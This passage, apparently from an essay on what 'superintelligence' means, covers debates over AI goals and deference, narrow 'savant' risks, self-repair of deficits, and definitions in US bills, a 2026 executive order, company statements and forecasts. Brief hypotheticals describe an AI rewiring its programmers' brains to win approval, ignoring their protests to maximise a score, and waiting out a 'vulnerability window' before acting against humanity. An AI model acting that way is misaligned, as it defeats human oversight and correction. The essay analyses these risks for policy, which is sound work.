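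Loosemore argues that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it sometimes has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protested that the drip was a mistake, it should treat their protest as evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong, whether or not it shared human values. Loosemore thinks the story makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care". He calls the assumption behind that answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and he expects any machine built on it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

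The usual reply is that understanding a goal is different from sharing it, so an AI may know what its programmers wanted and not care, without contradiction. Suppose programmers train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and give an AI the goal of getting the highest score from it. The AI may know that they wanted people to be happy. If it fills the galaxy with smiley faces anyway, it does so because its goal is the score, not because it misunderstood them.

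I think Loosemore is right about some designs and wrong about others. If the AI's goal is to do what its programmers meant, their protest is strong evidence that it is failing, and ignoring them would be stupid, but if its goal is to maximise a score, their protest is correct and still gives it no reason to stop. Loosemore has a good answer to one scenario, in which an AI that is supposed to check its plans with its programmers rewires their brains so that they approve. An AI that really followed an instruction to ask first would ask before it touched anyone's brain. But somebody still has to get the AI to follow that instruction rather than just maximise approval.

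*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* points out that if an AI might improve very quickly and unpredictably, people have to set its goals before it starts to learn, so they can't use what it later understands to help set them. But deep networks don't seem to learn that unpredictably below human level, so developers may be able to stop partway through training and use what the system already understands about human wishes to set its goals.

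That plan requires a system that understands people. A strict superintelligence would, because understanding people is an important domain, but the looser standard doesn't guarantee it. Loosemore finds it absurd for a machine to be brilliant at defeating humanity and hopeless at understanding it. His objection is fair if the machine wins by persuasion, which requires understanding people. It is weaker under the looser standard, because a machine like System J could do its damage through programming or biology instead.

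Suppose a hospital asks System J to make its patients happier. Many patients politely say they are fine when a nurse asks, and System J believes them. It concludes that being asked makes people happy, so it has nurses wake everyone every hour to ask again. A strict superintelligence whose goal was to maximise the number of patients who say they are fine might do the same, while knowing that they were miserable. The hospital could correct System J by explaining that the patients are being polite, but this wouldn't correct the strict superintelligence, because it would already know that.

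A commenter on Arbital's page on efficiency argues that assuming an agent is smarter than humans in every way makes the safety problem *easier*. The hospital example shows how this could be true. People have to guard against System J's misunderstandings as well as its goals, while a system that understands everyone perfectly can at least follow good instructions as intended.

Some people also expect a superintelligence to be wise. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes "general wisdom", which makes a superintelligence wise by definition. But if wisdom is a cognitive ability, such as knowing what makes a life go well, a machine could have it and still pursue something else. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that, in principle, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If wisdom also includes caring about the right things, the strict standard requires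 only part of it, and the looser standard may require none.

### When to defer to its judgement

In his 2014 book, Bostrom proposes a principle of epistemic deference, under which we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics. He applies this to hard questions, including what values a superintelligence should have. Since we might be wrong about ethics, he argues, we would do better to let it work out the answer than to write our own mistakes into its goals.

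The principle depends on the system being more accurate than people on most topics. Under the looser standard, people have to establish this separately for each domain, which is how Arbital's notion of efficiency already works. If a person can't predict the direction of System J's errors in chemistry, they have no reason to adjust its chemistry estimates, but that doesn't justify trusting its assessment of a salesman.

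Many practical questions involve more than one domain. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new drug works. The answer depends on whether the chemistry makes sense and whether the people who ran the trial are honest. Assume that an assessment is reliable only if both judgements are right, and that mistakes in the two are independent:

| Who judges | Chemistry right | Honesty right | Both right |
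|---|---|---|---|
| System J | 99% | 60% | 59% |
| A good human expert | 85% | 85% | 72% |
| System J on chemistry, the expert on honesty | 99% | 85% | 84% |

A hospital that deferred to System J about everything would do worse than one that never used it. The best policy is to rely on it for the part of the question about molecules but not the part about people. However, someone has to recognise that the drug question is partly about honesty, and System J is unlikely to flag this because it is just as confident about people as about molecules.

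A record of past answers would help the hospital decide when to defer, but it might not reveal what Casper calls an Achilles heel, a weakness that causes few or no failures in ordinary use. A system with such a weakness could have a perfect record until someone asked it a question designed to mislead it. It would therefore make sense to trust System J's answer about a drug more if the hospital's own chemists wrote the question than if the manufacturer did.

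Even a strict superintelligence would deserve deference only if people could find out what it really believed. It might understand economics perfectly but lie about it. Bostrom's qualification "whenever feasible" allows for this, but it is a big qualification, because the better a system is at persuasion, the harder its lies are to detect.

### How a savant could be the nearer danger

Sotos thinks people worry too much about how intelligent a machine is and too little about what it can control. He distinguishes a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. A superintelligence with no peripheral systems would be harmless, and an asteroid can cause mass extinction with no intelligence. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security services, and Sotos observes that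 he couldn't have killed a million people in two years if he had been in Switzerland.

Sotos argues that the nearer danger is a malicious person using a savant, his term for a narrow but brilliant program. The person supplies the general intelligence and the intention, and the savant supplies the missing skill. He adds that a dangerous savant must appear *before* any superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in every domain of interest, including the dangerous one. This shows only that the dangerous skill can't appear later than the superintelligence, since both could arrive at once in the same system. His ordering is still more likely because AI abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

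He also estimates how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose *N* people or machines could each end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. The median time that civilisation lasts, in years, is:

*T* = ln(0.5) / (*N* ln(1 − *P*))

With 3,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, *T* is 231 years. Adding one more person, or a superintelligence with the same *P*, shortens this by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, *T* is 23 years, and the same addition shortens it by less than seven hours. If people alone create a 99% chance of disaster over some period, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point.

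The small numbers depend on the machine being about as likely as a person to cause disaster. Sotos also considers a much more dangerous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. By his formula, it would add as much risk as about 50,000 people. If it joined the original 3,000, *T* would fall from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that 50,000 people with the power to end civilisation are a nearer and more likely prospect than a machine that wants to kill everyone. His formula neither supports nor contradicts that forecast.

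The formula also treats everyone as independent. A superintelligence could make the other 3,000 more dangerous by helping them, or less dangerous by stopping them. Police can also deter or arrest people, but those methods may not work on software.

But these objections don't affect the part of his argument that matters most for the two standards. A system can be dangerous because of a single strength, if someone or something uses that strength to cause harm, even if the system is bad at conversation and can't recognise a liar. Sotos points out that snakes, with their tiny brains, kill about a hundred thousand people a year. A strict superintelligence would probably be harder to stop, but if people start worrying only when one exists, it may be too late to prevent harm from a system with serious deficits.

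### When strengths can repair weaknesses

People who expect superintelligence to be very powerful may reply that a deficit gives only temporary protection, because a system could use its great strengths to fix its weaknesses or work around them. Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, and making money. He thinks a system with only some of these could use them to acquire others. For example, a system that excelled at improving its own intelligence could raise its other abilities, and an excellent strategist might arrange for human researchers to improve it.

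System J has a good chance of fixing its poor judgement of people. Its evaluators have told it that it outperforms only 40% of adults at this. It could collect thousands of recorded conversations in which later evidence showed who was lying, then use its programming skill to train a better model. Tests on new conversations would show whether the model worked. Once one copy had improved, it could pass what it had learned to the others, an advantage that Genewein and colleagues say digital minds have over biological ones.

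A system may not even need to repair its weakness. If it can earn money by solving engineering problems, it doesn't have to charm investors. It could also use tools, such as software that checks its mathematical proofs, or ask people for help. Asking people is risky for System J, because it lacks the skill to choose a trustworthy adviser. It would do better to let its developers choose the adviser.

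A weakness is much harder to repair when it affects the system's ability to judge whether a repair has worked. Suppose System J makes 100 changes to itself, half of which make it 10% more capable and half 10% less. If it can identify the good changes and keep only those, it ends up about 117 times as capable. If it can't and keeps them all, each pair of one good and one bad change leaves it with 99% of its previous capability (1.1 × 0.9), so it ends up about 40% less capable and may well rate itself as improved.

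Somebody else can remove this obstacle by publishing a good test of the weak ability. System J can then keep whatever changes raise its score, without relying on its own judgement. So tests that people design to find a system's deficits can also help it fix them. Where nobody has a good test, as with general wisdom, the deficit is more likely to last.

Casper gives two further reasons to doubt that Achilles heels would last. Some disappear once the system knows about them, especially if it understands decision theory well. And a system can often use even a flawed decision method to recognise that method's mistakes when it considers whether to keep using it. The agent in the box game could work out beforehand that its method would lose a dollar a round, and build a successor that used a better one. If the flaw came from unusual training, the successor might not go through that training and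 so might not inherit the flaw. Casper concludes that most Achilles heels are not stable by default in systems that create successors.

This conclusion applies to agents that think about their own methods and are free to build new versions of themselves. KataGo could do neither, and even its human developers couldn't completely remove its weakness by retraining it. A system also needs time and equipment. Sotos mentions a "vulnerability window" in which a superintelligence has a perfect plan but is still waiting for the physical things it requires. A system that hasn't yet repaired its deficits has a longer window, since it may not have a good plan yet.

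It would be reckless to rely on a deficit, particularly a measurable one, as a permanent safeguard. It would also be a mistake to describe a system as if it had already repaired every weakness it might one day repair.

### Claims that change standards halfway through

This table shows what follows just from calling a system superintelligent under each standard:

| Claim | What it needs | Strict standard | Looser standard |
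|---|---|---|---|
| It could start an intelligence explosion | skill at AI research, and returns that don't shrink too fast | it has the skill, but returns are uncertain | only if AI research is one of its strengths |
| People would never need to invent anything else | superior invention in every field, and docility | yes, if it is docile | no |
| Nobody could outwit it | efficiency in every domain that an opponent could use | yes, apart from any permitted exceptions | no |
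| It would understand what people meant | understanding of people | yes | no |
| It would want what people want | suitable goals | no | no |
| People should defer to it | accurate beliefs, honestly reported | on nearly every topic, if it is honest | only in domains where it has proved accurate |
| It could be very dangerous | one harmful strength and a way to use it | yes | only if a harmful ability is among its strengths |

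An argument goes wrong if it switches from one column to the other halfway through. For example:

1. System J is a superintelligence, since it is far ahead of every living scientist in three major fields.
2. No human can outwit a superintelligence.
3. So no human can outwit System J.

The first premise is true only under a looser standard, and the second only under the strict one. Relying on both standards in the same argument is a mistake philosophers call equivocation. It is easy to miss when the premises are far apart, such as when an article opens with an AI's mathematical discoveries and ends by asking how anyone could control it.

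The same mistake can make people too relaxed. Under the strict standard, today's AI isn't superintelligent, because it still has serious deficits. But under that standard, a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to threaten civilisation, as Sotos's savants show. So it doesn't follow from the deficits of today's AI that there is nothing to worry about yet.

A system that is far ahead of humans in virtually all domains is also far ahead in several, so every strict superintelligence also meets the looser standard. Anything true of *every* system that meets the looser standard is therefore true of strict superintelligences, but a claim about strict superintelligences may not hold for systems that meet only the looser standard. For example, Good's argument about machine design applies to strict superintelligences, but not to a system that is superb only at law and music.

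## What do laws, public appeals, forecasts and companies mean by the word?

The best-known public appeal about superintelligence defines it as superiority in nearly every cognitive domain, but lawmakers and companies often use looser definitions. A definition of "Super Intelligence" that now applies across the US executive branch is broad enough to include an ordinary spam filter.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

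The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared in October 2025 and has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it.

The call doesn't define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes the kind that leading AI companies want to build as one that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is the strict standard, because it requires a clear margin and leaves little room for deficits. The phrase "all humans" is less clear. It could mean each person separately, so that the system has to beat the best expert in every field, or everyone together, which is closer to the large expert groups that Genewein and colleagues use for comparison.

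Summaries of the statement often omit part of this definition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", leaving out the condition about essentially all tasks. System J could meet Bloomberg's definition but not the statement's, so someone who read only the news report might think the signatories wanted to ban System J.

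Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that the statement was too vague to turn into policy, partly because it had no definition of superintelligence that a law could use. One reply is that its stated aim is to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, not to serve as a draft law, and people can agree on a goal before lawyers work out the details. Even the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. But the United States and Russia have since disagreed about whether it allows very small tests, so leaving a term undefined may only postpone the dispute.

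Another reply is that the risk matters more than the label. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying, or of humanity losing control of the future, is very low. This is a reason for the ban, but a company couldn't use it to determine which systems the ban covers.

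### Two definitions in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* three weeks before the statement appeared. Under their bill, an AI is an artificial superintelligence if it has all three of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
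- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control.

The second condition is much looser than Bostrom's definition. A system only has to match humans, and "most" allows it serious deficits in nearly half of all domains. Many people would call such a system an AGI. The bill also doesn't specify which humans the system has to match. As Keep the Future Human points out, people vary so much at any given kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level.

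This definition has little effect on what the bill requires, though, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence and its main duties apply to developers of any system that takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Those developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The definition matters mainly for the programme's instructions, under which officials would assess whether AI systems could become superintelligent and propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalisation.

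The definition matters much more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. In an early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. By the time they introduced the bill, the definition had narrowed to systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

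Both versions include an alternative test, which a system meets if it can disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Hawley and Blumenthal join their conditions with "and", so each one narrows the definition, while Sanders and Casar use "or", so a system with many serious deficits could still be illegal if its strengths were dangerous enough.

Neither bill has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in January, and they could change the definition again.

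### What the White House means by "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as an existing federal statute defines "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

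This definition doesn't specify whom a system must outperform or by how much, so a system can qualify while being worse than humans at everything it does. It is even looser than a definition that counts any single superhuman skill as superintelligence. The order's stated reason for the new name is that today's best systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. That may be true of GPT-6 Astra, but the definition also covers a program that recommends films.

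The definition may be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new one that reflects the abilities of advanced systems. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order doesn't require the proposal to be made public. In the meantime, the order puts no obligations on companies, but it could cause confusion, because a "ban on superintelligence" would outlaw nearly all AI if an official read it using the government's definition.

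On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page agreement on controls and audits for companies that develop "frontier models", the most advanced ones. The accord is voluntary. It doesn't appear to define superintelligence, and its commitments don't depend on whether a model is superintelligent.

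The new dialogue between the United States and China doesn't seem to define superintelligence either. The US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September, while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The same talks can go by both names because the term names a topic for discussion and doesn't set a threshold that anyone has to measure.

### How OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft use the word

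OpenAI's *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023) describes superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It says that within ten years, AI might exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This is a demanding standard, but "most" allows for deficits in the rest. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT was already "in some big sense" more powerful than any human who had ever lived. He didn't call ChatGPT superintelligent, but it would already have qualified if that kind of power were enough.

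Meta used the word in two senses on the same day in July 2025. On a call with investors, Mark Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", which allows no deficits. In a public letter, he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals, create things and be better friends. The letter sets no standard for a product to meet. An assistant could do all this while being worse than many people at law or chemistry, although System J would give poor advice about friendship.

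Microsoft's term "medical superintelligence" requires superiority in only one domain. In June 2025, Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system solved up to 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the result doesn't show that the system beats doctors under normal conditions.

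Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, later proposed a wider category called "humanist superintelligence". He wants very advanced AI that always serves people, and expects it to focus on particular problems and domains. He treats these limits as part of the design because he thinks they help make superintelligence safe, but a system that stays within one domain isn't a superintelligence under the strict standard. The word "humanist" describes whom the system serves and doesn't specify how capable it has to be.

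These companies may all announce superintelligence without agreeing that any of the others has built it.

### How the question changes the forecast

Forecasters need a definition precise enough to settle whether a prediction came true. Two published questions about superintelligence show how much the wording matters.

In a survey published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers to consider a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how soon afterwards there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

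Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict how long after "weak" AGI the first superintelligence will arrive. To qualify, a system must be able to do any task that humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans. The examples include professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy and Nobel-level science. The system may design other machines to do the work and may take up to a week to learn or invent an ability it lacks.

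An AI could meet either the survey's definition of superintelligence or the one on Metaculus without meeting the other. An AI that far outperforms every human in 70% of professions but can't cook or play football, even through robots, would meet only the survey's. An AI that exactly equals the best human at every task would meet only the Metaculus definition, because it doesn't greatly surpass the best humans. Two forecasters answering different questions could therefore give very different dates while expecting the same course of events.

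The one-week rule is also unusual because a weakness doesn't count if the system can quickly repair it. A forecaster therefore has to predict how fast the system learns as well as what it can already do.

### A drug designer that can't manage a project

The main wordings compare as follows:

| Text | Domains | Humans to beat | Margin | Serious deficits allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | essentially all cognitive tasks | all humans | significant | very few |
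| Hawley and Blumenthal | most domains or tasks | unspecified | none, since a match is enough | many, but not in long autonomous work |
| Sanders and Casar, first test | most domains | unspecified | any | many |
| Sanders and Casar, second test | whatever disempowering humanity requires | humanity as a whole | enough to succeed | any that wouldn't prevent success |
| Executive order | any | none | none | unlimited |
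| OpenAI (2023) | most domains | experts | any | many |
| Meta, to investors | every way | unspecified | any | none |
| Microsoft, medical | medicine | doctors | unspecified | any outside medicine |
| Müller and Bostrom | most professions | every human | great | many |
| Metaculus | any human task, including physical ones | the best humans | none, since a match is enough | only those it can repair in a week |

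A hypothetical System D designs better medicines than any team of scientists. Evaluators test it in 20 domains. It is far ahead of everyone in four, including chemistry and biology, roughly matches an ordinary adult in twelve, and does worse than most people in the other four. One of those four is managing long projects, where after a day or two it loses track of what it has finished and orders the same experiment again.

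System D clearly falls outside the Statement on Superintelligence, OpenAI's 2023 description and Zuckerberg's definition for investors. It wouldn't meet the criteria of either forecasting question unless it could learn everything it lacks within a week. The executive order covers System D, as it does nearly all AI. A one-domain standard like Microsoft's would also cover it if the domain were drug design instead of medicine.

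The first version of the Sanders-Casar ban might well cover System D. If "human" means an ordinary adult, System D matches or exceeds human performance in 16 of 20 domains, which is surely a broad range. If it means an expert, the number falls to four. The later version requires a system to *exceed* humans in most domains, and System D exceeds even ordinary adults in only four. Building System D could therefore be a serious crime under the first version but not under the later one.

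American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague, and they usually resolve a real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. If the bill didn't specify which humans a system must outperform to count as superintelligent, the developer's lawyers would argue that it meant the best experts, and they might win.

The alternative test, according to the Los Angeles Times, is whether a system can "plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity. That would be a very long project, so System D would probably fail the test by itself. A person managing the project could make up for that weakness, and it is unclear whether the law would then count the abilities of the system alone or of the pair.

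Hawley and Blumenthal's definition excludes System D because it can't work autonomously for long. But the definition also covers any AI that someone could *easily modify* to meet it. Suppose an engineer spends an afternoon writing a program that keeps a list of finished tasks and gives System D one new task at a time. If this lets System D work for months, it could meet the first two conditions, and its status would depend on whether it could also change itself in ways that escape human control. As with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a small amount of added software can remove what looked like a serious deficit.

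### When a trigger comes too late or covers too much

A law with a strict threshold may apply too late to systems like Sotos's savants, which are dangerous despite their deficits. Suppose an AI overtakes human experts in one new domain every two months, and the third domain is virology. After six months, it could help someone design a dangerous virus. A law that requires superiority in most of 20 domains would not apply until the AI had overtaken experts in 11, which would happen 16 months later. A law that requires 19 of the 20 would apply 16 months after that.

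A strict definition is also hard to enforce before a system exists. Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so a ban on *developing* superintelligence requires them to predict a model's abilities. The Sanders-Casar bill partly allows for this problem, since its new federal department would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence that somebody built anyway.

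The opposite mistake is a trigger so loose that it covers useful specialised tools. If superiority in one important domain were enough, the law would ban System D, Microsoft's diagnostic system and AlphaFold. Few supporters of a ban on superintelligence want this. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said his bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

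Lawmakers can't avoid both mistakes just by choosing a number of domains between one and 20, because the danger depends on which abilities a system has, not how many.

### Computing power and named capabilities

Lawmakers could instead use the computing power needed to train a system. Developers can estimate this before they start, and nobody has to decide what intelligence is. But the proposed thresholds differ. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the Sanders-Casar bill would pause the development of systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's figure. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall under the Sanders-Casar bill but not Hawley and Blumenthal's.

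A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for the same abilities halves each year, a system that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need only 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over three years. The House bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold annually. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require congressional approval for any new definition. That process is harder for officials to abuse but could be much too slow.

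The bigger problem is that computing power is a poor guide to what a system is good at. If System D is a fairly small model trained mostly on molecules, it could fall below both thresholds, while a huge model that writes advertisements would be covered. For this reason, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It required reports on those models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and on general models above 10<sup>26</sup>.

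Sanders and Casar's bill adds a list of capabilities. According to Roll Call, it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. A law like this can apply to a dangerous system even if it has many deficits.

A definition that names specific capabilities can still cover too much. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a program that searched for medicines and normally penalised toxic molecules, and changed it to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. These were designs on a computer, and making them would have required equipment and skill. But they show why a ban on any system that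 could help design chemical weapons might also cover System D, which is good at designing medicines partly because it can predict which molecules harm the body.

The other two characteristics are even broader if read literally. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and an assistant that rewrites its own saved instructions modifies its own functions. A workable list therefore has to specify, as a definition of superintelligence does, what the system is compared with and how large the difference must be. For chemical weapons, the comparison might be with a chemistry graduate who has a search engine, and the difference might be a large increase in that person's chance of success. Testers could measure this without deciding whether the system is superintelligent.

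The law could also regulate how people use a capability instead of banning every system that has it. For example, a hospital could let approved chemists use System D on secure computers, while the law kept the model off the open internet. This would preserve most of the medical benefit, but it would depend on preventing theft of the model.

The best approach is probably to test general models above a set threshold of computing power, with a lower threshold for models that specialise in biology or chemistry, and then to base restrictions on the test results for named capabilities. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill already contains the first step. The strict definition could still describe what an international ban is ultimately meant to prevent, but regulators could act before a system met it.
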